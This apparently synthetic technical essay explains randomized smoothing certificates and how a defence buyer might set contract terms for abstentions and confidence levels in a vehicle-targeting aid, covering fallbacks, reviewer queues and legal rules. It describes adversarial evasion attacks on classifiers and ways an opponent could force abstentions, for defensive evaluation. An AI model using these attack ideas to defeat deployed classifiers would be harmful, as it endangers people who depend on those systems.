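# Abstention and confidence levels in randomized smoothing certificates as contract terms

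## How a smoothed classifier answers, certifies and abstains

Randomized smoothing makes an image classifier provably resistant to small changes in its input. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with fresh random noise added, and the label with the most votes becomes the answer. If that label wins by a large enough margin, a short calculation converts the vote count into a certificate, which is a statement that no change to the image below a given size can alter the label. If the vote is too close, the system abstains and returns no label. Answers and certificates are based on a finite number of random samples, so each holds only at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%.

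A defence ministry buying a targeting aid can require it to earn enough of these certificates on a test set before the ministry takes delivery. Defence agencies have been interested in the method for some years. South Korea's arms procurement agency and its defence research agency, for example, funded *SmoothMix* (2021), a way of training smoothed classifiers. The contract's confidence level and its treatment of abstentions have financial consequences, and drafting these terms requires some knowledge of the certification procedure.

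### Why a buyer might want a proven radius

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls the use of such inputs an evasion attack. Some of these attacks alter physical objects. For example, researchers have made a classifier mislabel road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. An opponent has reason to try something similar to get a tank classified as a lorry.

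The natural test is to attack the aid and record how often the attacks fail. A US military buyer already has tools for this in HEART, a software library in the Pentagon's JATIC testing programme. But a failed attack is evidence about that attack only. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that a high robustness score may reflect a strong defence or simply a weak attack, and that the standard attack suite can't distinguish the two. Any successful attack puts an upper limit on the smallest change that flips the label, but a better attack may always find a smaller change. Attackers have repeatedly broken published defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how they evaded ten out of ten detection methods, then broke seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference, then all thirteen in a later batch.

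A certificate gives a lower bound on the smallest harmful change to an image. If the classifier labels the image correctly, a buyer with both a certificate and attack results knows that the smallest harmful change lies between the certified radius and the size of the smallest successful attack found so far. NIST counts randomized smoothing among three classes of defence that have held up, alongside training on adversarial examples and formal verification. It also notes that randomized smoothing lowers accuracy and provides certificates for only some of the test inputs.

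The radii are also small, typically smaller than changes a person would fail to notice, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. They cover only the kind of change that the distance measures, so a rotated or shifted image usually falls outside them. The attack record is therefore still useful to a buyer who gets certificates.

### The smoothed classifier

In the hypothetical example used from here on, a seller offers an aid that sorts images of vehicles into hostile, friendly and civilian. The contract sets a noise level of 0.25 and a required radius of 0.5, and the acceptance test uses 500 images.

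Inside the aid sits a base classifier f, an ordinary trained network that takes an image x and returns one label. Smoothing adds to every pixel value an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier g as the one that returns whichever label f gives most often under this noise:

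g(x) = the label c that maximises P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Earlier work had already proved guarantees for this construction, but looser ones. Cohen and colleagues proved the formula that the field now uses.

The size of a change is measured as a Euclidean, or L2, distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 is enough to move a single value by half its range, 100 values by about 13 brightness levels out of 255 each, or all the colour values of a 224 × 224 image by about a third of a level each. At σ = 0.25, a typical noise sample on such an image has an L2 size of about 97, nearly 200 times the required radius. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this large random noise drowns out the small deliberate change.

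No one can compute g exactly when f is a neural network, because that would require labeling every possible noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues therefore give two sampling procedures. PREDICT estimates the label, and CERTIFY estimates the label and a radius.

### PREDICT

PREDICT makes n noisy copies of the image, runs each through the base classifier and counts the labels. It then takes the two labels with the most votes and uses a two-sided binomial test to calculate the probability of a split at least this uneven if both were equally likely. If that probability (the p-value) is at most α, the failure probability, PREDICT returns the leading label. Otherwise it abstains. With probability at least 1 − α over the random noise, PREDICT either returns the label g assigns to the image or abstains.

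With 100 copies and α = 0.001, the leading label needs 67 votes if only two labels receive any. A 66–34 split has a p-value of about 0.0018, so the aid abstains, even though most people would call that a clear majority. If three labels receive votes, the test ignores those for the third. For example, if 60 copies are classified as hostile, 25 as friendly and 15 as civilian, the test uses 60 out of 85 votes. The p-value is about 0.0002, so the aid answers "hostile" with fewer than the 67 votes it would need if only two labels received votes.

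### CERTIFY

Computing a radius takes more work than choosing a label, because the radius depends on the size of the leading label's share as well as on which label leads. One of the 500 test images, with α = 0.001, serves as an example.

1. CERTIFY draws a small first batch, n₀ = 100 noisy copies, and takes the most frequent label as its guess. Here the guess is "hostile".
2. It discards that batch and draws n = 100,000 fresh copies. The base classifier labels 98,000 of them hostile.
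3. It computes a lower bound on the true share of hostile votes. The observed share is 0.98, but luck may have inflated it. The Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard tool for binomial counts, is the share at which 98,000 or more votes would turn up with probability exactly α. That gives about 0.9786.
4. If the bound is above one half, CERTIFY returns the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). If not, it abstains.

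The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. For 0.9786 it gives 2.026, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.026, or about 0.51, just above the required 0.5. If the base classifier had labelled 97,800 copies hostile instead of 98,000, the radius would have been below 0.5.

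Step 2 uses a fresh batch because a label that wins a small vote has probably had some luck, and reusing the same copies to estimate its share would carry that luck into the certificate. The two-stage design is still standard after seven years. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting the fingerprints that software uses to match images, follows it step for step. It writes the bound as the α-quantile of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution, where k is the number of votes for the guessed label. A tester can compute this bound with any statistics package.

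PREDICT and CERTIFY do not always abstain on the same images. Suppose the true shares are 45% hostile, 30% friendly and 25% civilian. PREDICT will answer "hostile" once it has enough copies, because hostile clearly beats friendly, but CERTIFY will abstain however many copies it draws, because hostile never reaches half. The full theorem uses a lower bound on the leader's share and an upper bound on the runner-up's, and gives a radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(leader) − Φ⁻¹(runner-up)). CERTIFY simplifies this by giving the runner-up every vote that the leader did not get. Cohen and colleagues found that the remaining votes usually go to a single label, so the simplification tends to reduce the radius only slightly, but an aid with three labels will meet some images where CERTIFY abstains and the full theorem would have given a certificate.

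### Why the radius formula holds

Suppose the base classifier labels at least a share p of the noisy copies of x "hostile", and an opponent then shifts the image by δ. The noisy copies now scatter around x + δ instead of x. The smoothed classifier still answers "hostile" if the base classifier gives that label to more than half of them.

Nothing is known about the base classifier except the share p, so the proof must cover the worst case. Among all base classifiers that give "hostile" a share of at least p around x, the worst is the one that gives it the smallest share around x + δ. This classifier assigns its non-hostile labels to the noisy images whose probability increases by the largest factor when the noise is centered on x + δ instead of x. For Gaussian noise, those are the images that lie furthest in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore splits the space of images with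 a flat boundary at right angles to δ, answering "hostile" on the near side and something else beyond. The argument is close to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about the most powerful statistical test.

This leaves a problem in one dimension. The boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations away from x, and the shift uses up ‖δ‖/σ of them, where ‖δ‖ is the L2 size of the change. The hostile share that remains is

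Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

which stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). Any real base classifier keeps at least that share.

In the worked image, the boundary is 2.026 standard deviations away. A shift of 0.25 is one standard deviation and leaves a hostile share of at least 85%. A shift of 0.5 is two standard deviations and leaves at least 51%. The guarantee ends at a shift of 0.506.

The proof assumes nothing about how the base classifier works inside, so a buyer who cannot inspect the seller's network need only run it and count labels. Vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any change larger than the radius, there is some base classifier with the same vote shares whose smoothed label flips. A particular smoothed classifier may still be much more robust than its certificate indicates. Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which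 no change of any size alters the label, yet the certified radius is arbitrarily close to zero.

### What σ, n, n₀ and α do

The noise level σ multiplies the radius, so a seller can seek larger radii by raising σ, but the base classifier then has to recognise vehicles through heavier noise. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, Cohen and colleagues measured 67% ordinary accuracy for the smoothed classifier at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. At σ = 1 they could still certify 12% of images at a radius of 3, which is far larger than any radius σ = 0.25 could certify.

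Those figures come from base classifiers trained on noisy images, with the same σ in training as in certification. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy drops sharply without such training, and concludes that smoothing in practice cannot directly certify an off-the-shelf model. A buyer therefore has reason to ask about noise training when a seller proposes to add smoothing to an existing network.

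Smoothing with random noise performed badly in the closest published parallel to the running example, *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026). The paper used 500 radar images, 50 from each of ten classes of ground vehicle. An undefended classifier scored 90%, and an attack that changed no pixel by more than 0.005 reduced that to zero. A pretrained classifier smoothed by majority vote over 100 noisy copies scored 99% on clean images at σ = 0.002, 29% at σ = 0.01 and 20% at σ = 0.02. At σ = 0.002, the same attack also reduced the smoothed classifier's score to zero.

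That last result does not contradict the theorem, because the attack was far larger than any change smoothing could have certified at that noise level. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.005 at every pixel of a 128 × 128 image has an L2 size of 0.64. At σ = 0.002, even 100,000 unanimous votes would certify a radius of less than 0.01. Pixel scale also matters, because many networks rescale an image before they process it, and a radius of 0.5 is a different amount of change before and after rescaling. Cohen and colleagues add the noise before rescaling, so their radii refer to the original image.

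The number of copies, n, determines how close the lower bound is to the observed share. The table shows the effect of n for an image on which 98% of the copies agree, at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies (n) | Lower bound on the share | Certified radius | Radius if all copies agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.893 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.962 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.975 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
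| 100,000 | 0.979 | 0.51 | 0.95 |

An image with the same 98% vote fails the required radius of 0.5 at 10,000 copies and passes at 100,000. With 100 copies no image can pass, however good the aid is, because even a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of only 0.933. For n copies, a unanimous vote gives a bound of α^(1/n), which rises slowly with n but stays below 1, so every combination of σ, n and α has a maximum radius.

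A large n takes a lot of computing time. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a single graphics card, or about 15 hours for a test of 500 images. *RRISE* (2026), which proposes a faster substitute, gives a figure of over 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images. The computing time is a modest burden for an acceptance test but too long for a crew waiting on an answer.

The first batch n₀ can be small because it only has to pick the label likely to win the vote. If it picks the wrong label, the fresh votes will almost always show that label below one half, so CERTIFY abstains and the seller gets no certificate. Very rarely, a wrong pick leads to a false certificate.

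The failure probability α limits the chance that unlucky noise produces a wrong answer or an unsound certificate. What that chance covers in a test of hundreds of images is a separate question. When n is large, α has little effect on the radius. In the worked example, cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the radius only from 0.506 to 0.503.

### The ideal classifier and the delivered one

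The theorem is about g, an ideal classifier that gives every image a definite label, except in exact ties, and never abstains. The product in the vehicle estimates g from a limited number of randomly perturbed copies of the image, and it sometimes abstains.

The gap is wide in practice because using more copies takes more time. Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT with 100 copies in 0.15 seconds per image, so a seller has good reason to certify with 100,000 copies in the laboratory and field the aid with 100. If an image's true shares are 67% hostile and 33% friendly, the ideal classifier labels it hostile every time, and CERTIFY with 100,000 copies would typically give it a radius of about 0.11. The fielded aid needs 67 votes out of 100 to return a label, so it will label the same image on roughly half its attempts and abstain on the rest.

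A certificate covers the label that g would give. It doesn't guarantee that the fielded aid will return that label, and near the edge of the radius the aid may well fail to. In the worked image, a change of size 0.5 can push the hostile share down to 51%, where a vote of 100 copies almost always ends in abstention. An opponent can therefore make the aid abstain without changing g's label.

### Certified accuracy in the running example

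A certificate also doesn't show whether the label is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that it measures the distance to the nearest change of label, whatever the label is. An aid that called every vehicle hostile would earn a certificate on every image. A smoothed classifier could also certify an image that an opponent had already altered, if the false label drew enough votes. Crews in the field don't have the true label, so they cannot tell from a certificate whether the aid's label is correct.

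An acceptance test can also check whether the labels are correct, because the tester knows what each vehicle is. The usual score is certified accuracy, the share of all test inputs that receive the correct label and a certificate of at least the required radius. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5 on a sample of 500 ImageNet images. Random guessing would be right one time in a thousand. They call their figure approximate because each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

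In the hypothetical test, 430 of the 500 vehicle images receive the correct label and a radius of at least 0.5, for a certified accuracy of 86%. On each of the other 70, the aid gives the wrong label, abstains, or gives the right label with a radius below 0.5. Images in the last group may be fragile, or they may only have needed more noisy copies. For example, an image with a 98% vote would be among the 70 if the tester had stopped at 10,000 copies.

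## What happens in operation when a targeting aid abstains

When the fielded aid abstains, the crew still has a vehicle in view and must decide what to do, using a fallback that may be a person's judgement, another sensor, another program or a pause. A buyer should choose the fallback and decide what part the aid plays in an attack before deciding how to score abstentions in the acceptance test, because an abstention may delay the crew by a few seconds in one use and remove the last warning before a mistaken attack in another.

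The crew must also be able to recognise an abstention. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on automatic target recognition, describes a basic two-stage design in which a prescreener picks out possible targets and a classifier sorts them. If no label appears beside a vehicle, the prescreener may have missed it, the classifier may have abstained, or the equipment may have failed. The chapter lists the system's health and the quality of the input data among the things a recogniser can report, so a buyer can ask for a different symbol in each case. According to the chapter, it is up to the buyer to describe requirements "in excruciating detail", and the meaning of a missing label is worth including.

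### Aids that nominate and aids that warn

A crew could use the hypothetical aid's three labels in two ways. In the nominating role, a "hostile" label puts a vehicle on the list of possible targets. An abstention keeps the vehicle off the list, so the crew attacks it later or not at all. In the warning role, the crew has already chosen a target by other means, and the aid interrupts if it labels the target friendly or civilian. If the aid abstains, it does not interrupt, and the attack goes ahead.

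A contract clause such as "if the aid abstains, the system takes no action" therefore stops an attack that depends on the aid nominating a target, but allows an attack that only a warning from the aid would have stopped.

Many buyers will want one aid both to nominate targets and to warn the crew. They can have an abstention block the nomination and raise a caution, "unidentified vehicle", which the crew must clear before firing. This closes the gap in the warning role but produces many more cautions. At 600 images an hour and a 10% abstention rate, the crew would see 60 an hour, and people who clear dozens of harmless cautions may stop looking closely at them.

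### What each fallback costs and assumes

Referring a case to a person takes as long as the review plus any wait for a reviewer. It also relies on the reviewer seeing at least as much as the aid, but the reviewer often sees less. In one example from the textbook chapter, the recogniser receives 14-bit images at 120 frames a second, while the operator watches 8-bit video at 30. The operator's video has 256 brightness levels instead of 16,384, so it may not show a faint thermal outline.

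An unmanned vehicle also needs a working radio link to refer a case to a human reviewer. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this link as the shared weakness of today's drones, because jamming, terrain or distance can cut it. The paper also says that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike mission has a crew of three to six people for a single first-person-view drone, so spare reviewers may be hard to find.

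Looking again can mean drawing more noisy copies of the same image. At the speeds Cohen and colleagues measured, 1,000 copies take one to two seconds and are enough to get an answer for almost any image with a true split of 67–33. An image with a 51–49 split would need about 27,000 copies, or 30 seconds, for an even chance of an answer.

The designer should fix the number of extra noisy copies in advance. If the aid keeps drawing batches of 100 until one gives an answer, each batch adds another chance of error. With a failure probability of 0.001 per batch, ten batches can raise the total chance of a wrong label to about 1%.

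More copies can't remove fog or a misleading paint scheme, so the aid may need a new picture. The textbook chapter notes that a recogniser can command its sensor to change mode, alter its exposure or turn in another direction. The next video frame arrives within a thirtieth of a second but shows nearly the same scene. The time needed to get a view from another angle or from a radar depends on the platform, and the new view helps only if it isn't affected by the same problem as the first. Some systems get no second picture. For example, an unattended ground sensor usually captures a single frame when a passing vehicle triggers it.

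A seller may offer to reduce abstentions without new data by discarding the noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure and counting votes among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that the usual radius formula can then give a false certificate. The formula's proof needs each label's share of all noisy copies. A share of the kept copies behaves differently, because a small change to the image can change how many copies are kept.

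Suppose the filter keeps 10,000 of 100,000 copies and the base classifier labels 9,800 of those hostile. If the tester treats this as a 98% vote, the radius at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001 is 0.49. If the tester counts the discarded copies in the total, "hostile" has just under 10% of the votes and its rivals have 0.2%. The corrected procedure in the paper then certifies a radius of only about 0.19. Khilji and colleagues found verified label changes inside the radii that one published filter had produced with the faulty method.

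The fastest fallback is to hand the image to a simpler classifier, such as the base classifier run once without noise, which takes a millisecond or two on the same hardware. This fallback relies on a weaker method being right on the images where the stronger one abstained, and the label it returns has no certificate. An opponent who can force an abstention then has to fool only an undefended network, which Brignac and colleagues did with radar images.

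Holding means that the weapon waits. This needs no extra equipment, but it has no natural end, so the buyer has to set a time limit and specify what happens when it expires. The crew has to assume that the vehicle will stay in view and do no harm in the meantime, which is usually reasonable for a parked lorry but not for a vehicle driving at the crew's checkpoint.

The table sets out what can go wrong with each fallback in the two roles.

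| Fallback | Aid that nominates hostile vehicles | Aid that warns of friendly or civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Refer to a person | The target may leave, or fire first, during the review | The attack may go ahead before the review ends |
| Look again | The platform stays exposed while it gets a second view | The attack may go ahead before the second view arrives |
| Simpler classifier | An uncertified "hostile" label may start a mistaken attack | An uncertified "hostile" label may suppress a needed warning |
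| Hold | A real threat goes unanswered | The crew may fire anyway, unless the hold also stops the weapon |

In the warning role, a fallback that takes time works only if the aid is linked to the decision to fire. If the aid can only display messages, the attack continues while the fallback runs. A buyer who wants a safe warning aid therefore needs an interlock, or at least a firing procedure, as well as a classifier.

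### How many abstentions one reviewer can handle

Suppose the aid processes 600 images an hour and a human takes 30 seconds to review each abstention. One reviewer can complete 120 reviews an hour, or 20% of the images, so a 20% abstention rate leaves the reviewer no spare time.

Delays become serious well before that point, because abstentions don't arrive at even intervals. If images arrive at random moments and every review takes exactly 30 seconds, then by standard queueing theory the average wait before a review starts is 30 × ρ / (2(1 − ρ)) seconds, where ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy.

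| Abstention rate | Reviews needed per hour | Reviewer's time in use | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 25% | 5 seconds |
| 10% | 60 | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 15% | 90 | 75% | 45 seconds |
| 18% | 108 | 90% | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 20% | 120 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The figures are for a reviewer who does nothing else. If the same person must also confirm every "hostile" label, and the aid gives that label to 10% of images, confirmations take half the reviewer's time. If the aid also abstains on 10% of images, reviewing those takes the other half.

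A daily average can also hide short periods of frequent abstention. Suppose the aid normally abstains on 10% of images, but fog raises that to 50% for ten minutes. In that time the aid refers 50 images, the reviewer clears 20, and 30 are left waiting. The last of them will wait 15 minutes. Once the fog lifts, one new image a minute joins the queue and the reviewer clears two, so the backlog takes another half hour to disappear. An opponent who can force abstentions could create the same backlog.

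Reviewers' capacity and accuracy can change which of two bids is better. For example, one aid might abstain on 30 of 600 images an hour and mislabel 12, while a more cautious aid abstains on 120 and mislabels 2. With one reviewer, the cautious aid's queue grows without limit. With two, the average wait is about five seconds, and the better choice depends on how often reviewers make mistakes. If they mislabel 5% of the images they receive, the cautious aid and its reviewers make a total of 8 errors an hour, compared with 13.5 for the other aid and its reviewers. At a 15% error rate, the cautious aid's total rises to 20 and the other's to 16.5. The totals are equal when reviewers mislabel about 11%. Any score with a fixed penalty for each abstention therefore includes a guess about the reviewers' error rate, even if the drafter didn't intend to make one.

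### How people judge the images an aid hands over

The aid sends reviewers the harder images, and the message that accompanies them affects how well people do, so the reviewers' error rate on ordinary images is a poor input to the calculation. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reports experiments on the effect of the message, using real conservation data and a selective prediction system, which answers some cases and defers the rest to a person. The combination had a higher expected accuracy than either the person or the system alone.

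The researchers varied whether the message showed the system's prediction and whether it showed that the system had deferred. People were significantly more accurate when they knew that the system had deferred but didn't see its prediction.

For a smoothed classifier, that result favours a display that reads "no answer, identify visually" over one that reads "probably hostile, 60 votes of 100". A reviewer who sees the leading label may give it more weight than the vote justifies. A buyer can leave the provisional label out when the aid abstains and still show confidence with each answer it gives. *An informative confidence metric for ATR*, a 2003 paper on recognising targets in radar images, holds that an image analyst gets the most value from a declaration when a measure of confidence comes with it. That advice concerns the labels a system does declare, so it does not conflict with withholding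 a label on abstention.

The conservation experiments are only modest evidence about soldiers. Judging wildlife data is very different from identifying vehicles under fire, and a tired crew may react differently to a bare "no answer". The paper recommends evaluating the accuracy of the human and the system together. A buyer could show trained crews images on which the aid had abstained, vary the display, and record both errors and time. To detect an improvement from 85% to 90% accuracy, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of finding it, the buyer would need nearly 700 independent judgements for each version of the display.

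### Why an abstention is not evidence about the vehicle

The crew sees the same symbol whether the vote was too close to settle because of fog, an odd viewing angle, a vehicle type missing from the training data, a deliberate alteration, or a sample of only 100 copies when 1,000 would have given an answer.

A 60–40 vote for "hostile" means the base classifier gave that label to 60% of the noisy copies of one picture. It is not the probability that the vehicle is hostile, which also depends on how many hostile vehicles are in the area and how often the aid abstains on hostile and non-hostile vehicles.

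Suppose 60 of the hour's 600 images show hostile vehicles. If the aid abstains on 10% of those images and 10% of the rest, one abstention in ten is a hostile vehicle, the same share as in the whole set, so the crew learns nothing from an abstention about whether the vehicle is hostile. If camouflage raises the abstention rate on hostile vehicles to 30% while the rate on other images stays at 10%, a quarter of all abstentions are hostile. If the hostile vehicles are a familiar model and the aid abstains on only 5% of them, the share falls to about one in twenty. A crew could use an abstention as a weak clue if it knew the day's rates, but they change with the weather, the terrain and the opponent, and nobody measures them in time.

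Abstentions are a poor alarm for tampering because an aid can also abstain on harmless images. If it did so 60 times an hour, operators would get 60 false alarms an hour. An aid can also give an answer on an image that has been tampered with.

### What the law says about doubt

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, contains the best-known rules on doubtful targets. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52(3) requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a house, school or other object that normally serves civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to halt the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not.

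These rules apply when the people who decide are in doubt, and an aid's abstention does not settle whether they are. A commander may have other evidence, such as radio intercepts and a clear view of a gun turret, that leaves little doubt about the target. A confident label from the aid also does not remove doubt raised by other information.

Article 52(3) is awkward to apply to vehicles. If a reviewer can see that the vehicle is a bus but can't tell whether soldiers are using it, the presumption applies. If the reviewer can't tell a bus from a troop carrier, it is less clear that the object normally serves civilian purposes, so the rule on doubtful persons and the duty to verify matter more. The duty to verify requires doing what is feasible, so the choice of fallback has some legal weight. If a second sensor could resolve the doubt in five seconds, a commander will find it hard to explain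 attacking without waiting for it. None of these doubt rules covers friendly forces, so a buyer who wants protection against friendly fire has to write a separate rule.

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. The original 2015 edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual cited both doubt rules but denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, according to a commentary in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of posts from the Lieber Institute at West Point. The department reversed that position on 31 July 2023. Section 5.4.3.2, quoted in another Lieber Institute post, now requires commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. Unlike Article 52(3), this wording covers every kind of object, so it applies to the vehicle that might be a bus or a troop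 carrier.

The revision also added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets, according to the department's announcement in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. In the manual, the presumption is a starting point for good-faith military judgement. The department's press release, reprinted in MilitarySpot's *DoD Updates Its Law of War Manual*, states that the law does not prevent commanders from acting quickly on what they know.

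A practitioner writing for the Lieber Institute points out that some doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that the manual does not state how much certainty overcomes the presumption. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, likewise considers the changes significant but confusing to implement. Writing the certificate's 99.9% confidence level into the contract would not supply the missing threshold, because that number covers only the random noise samples, not the chance that the vehicle is a lawful target.

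Allied buyers use different phrases about human control. The Cove, an Australian Army professional reading site, lists several, including "appropriate human oversight" from the British defence ministry's 2024 publication on AI and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from NATO's principles. Neither phrase covers what a crew should do when an aid gives no answer, so the contract and the operating procedures have to cover it.

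### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's rule for weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is more specific. It requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon system will complete engagements as its commander and operator intended, within limits such as time and area. If the system cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

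Two of the fallbacks fit this rule easily. Referral obtains operator input, and a hold can end the engagement if it has a time limit. Handing over to a simpler classifier is harder to justify. A seller could argue that the second classifier is part of the design, so the system can still complete the engagement as intended. The seller would need to support that argument with test results for the second classifier on the images the first one could not label, because high accuracy on ordinary images would not support it.

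The directive covers only some targeting aids. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons that identify potential targets and cue them to operators, if an operator still chooses what to engage. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. It would normally cover an aid inside a tank's fire control, but it might not cover the same software on an unarmed reconnaissance drone. A buyer who wants the same behaviour from both can put the terminate-or-ask rule into the contract.

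A seller cannot satisfy the directive with an aid that hardly ever answers. The directive's glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, and notes that this does not mean never engaging. It defines failure as any inability to perform as intended or designed, and lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes. An abstention caused by a decoy could therefore count as a failure, while one in thick fog may be what the designer intended. A contract that uses the word "failure" needs to state which abstentions it includes.

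The directive also affects how the crew sees an abstention, since the interface must give clear feedback on the system's status and show which actions the operator has to perform. A separate "no answer" symbol with an instruction to identify the vehicle would meet both requirements, even if the display hides the vote count. Another reason to choose the fallback early is that adding one after delivery may lead to more testing, because the Pentagon's test office can require extra trials for each new or revised operating state.

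The directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Under that definition, a fallback that removes the operator when the radio link fails could move a targeting aid into a category that generally needs senior approval before development and again before fielding.

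A drafter should check which version of the directive is in force on the day of signature and cite it by date. If the contract also states the terminate-or-ask rule in its own text, the seller's obligation will still apply if the directive changes.

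## How to count abstentions in the acceptance score

A buyer who knows what the crew will do when the aid abstains can decide whether an abstention should count as heavily as a wrong label. The two count the same in certified accuracy, so two sellers who both report 86% on the 500-image test could have different numbers of abstentions and wrong labels.

| Result on 500 images | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|
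| Correct label, radius of at least 0.5 | 430 | 430 |
| Correct label, radius below 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| CERTIFY abstains | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong label | 10 | 40 |

Aid B mislabels four times as many vehicles as aid A, but a buyer who sees only the two scores would probably pick the cheaper one.

### Four ways to miss

A wrong label means the base classifier misclassifies the vehicle in most noisy copies. Drawing more copies only confirms the wrong label, so the seller needs a better network.

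An abstention by PREDICT means that the fielded aid's 100 copies did not settle the vote, and more copies usually would.

In the laboratory, CERTIFY usually abstains for a different reason, which is that no label has a clear majority. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, a label needs only about 50.5% of the votes to get a radius above zero.

In the last kind of miss, the aid labels the vehicle correctly, but the vote is too weak to prove that the label holds up to a radius of 0.5. Certified accuracy gives no credit for a correct label with a radius of 0.49, the same as for a wrong label.

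The table of two bids covers only the CERTIFY run. To count PREDICT's abstentions, the tester has to run the aid again with the number of copies the aid will use in the field. That second run also shows how many wrong labels the crew would see.

### How often CERTIFY abstains

Research papers often leave out CERTIFY's abstention rate. Salman, Yang and colleagues published it for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). They compared Cohen and colleagues' classifiers, trained on noisy images, with classifiers they trained by their own method. During training, this method searches for small image changes that fool the smoothed classifier, then trains the network on noisy copies of the altered images. The table gives results for the classifier with the highest certified accuracy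 at each radius.

| Required radius | Noise training: certified accuracy | Noise training: abstentions | Adversarial training: certified accuracy | Adversarial training: abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 8.0% | 73% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 15.2% | 58% | 3.3% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 29.5% | 38% | 5.8% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 29.5% | 18% | 13.2% |

CERTIFY's abstention test runs before anyone compares the radius with a requirement, so the required radius doesn't directly cause abstentions. The rates rise down the table because different classifiers do best at different radii. Judging by the accuracy figures that Cohen and colleagues published, the noise-trained rows come from classifiers with σ = 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1, so abstentions roughly doubled each time the noise level doubled. A buyer who asks for a larger radius may therefore get more abstentions.

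The seller can reduce abstentions by changing how it trains the network. At a radius of 0.5, adversarial training cut abstentions from 15.2% to 3.3% and raised certified accuracy by 15 points. A high abstention rate may mean that the seller trained the network badly, and a buyer need not accept it as an unavoidable result of smoothing.

Salman and colleagues add that prediction tends to abstain less often than certification. That makes sense when both procedures use the same large number of copies, because PREDICT does not need a majority. But a fielded aid with 100 copies can abstain more often than CERTIFY does with 100,000. If an image's true shares are 60% hostile and 40% friendly, CERTIFY will almost always give it a small radius of about 0.06, while the fielded aid will abstain on it about nine times in ten. A contract that limits "abstentions" to 5% without naming the procedure and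 the number of copies could refer to two very different rates.

### Four counting rules on one set of results

Let C, W and A be the shares of test images that receive a correct label, a wrong label and an abstention. A buyer could combine them in four ways.

1. Count abstentions as failures. The score is C.
2. Leave abstentions out of the denominator. The score is C/(C + W), the accuracy among answered inputs.
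3. Set separate caps. The aid passes if W and A are both within their limits.
4. Charge for each abstention. The score is W + cA, where c is the cost of an abstention relative to an error, and the lowest score wins.

The rules can rank two aids differently, even when both use the same network. Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet with one smoothed classifier, at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, and changed only the number of noisy copies. The top three rows of the table are their results, and the rest are calculated from those results using rules 2 and 4.

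| | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65% | 68% | 69% |
| Wrong | 23% | 28% | 30% |
| Abstained | 12% | 4% | 1% |
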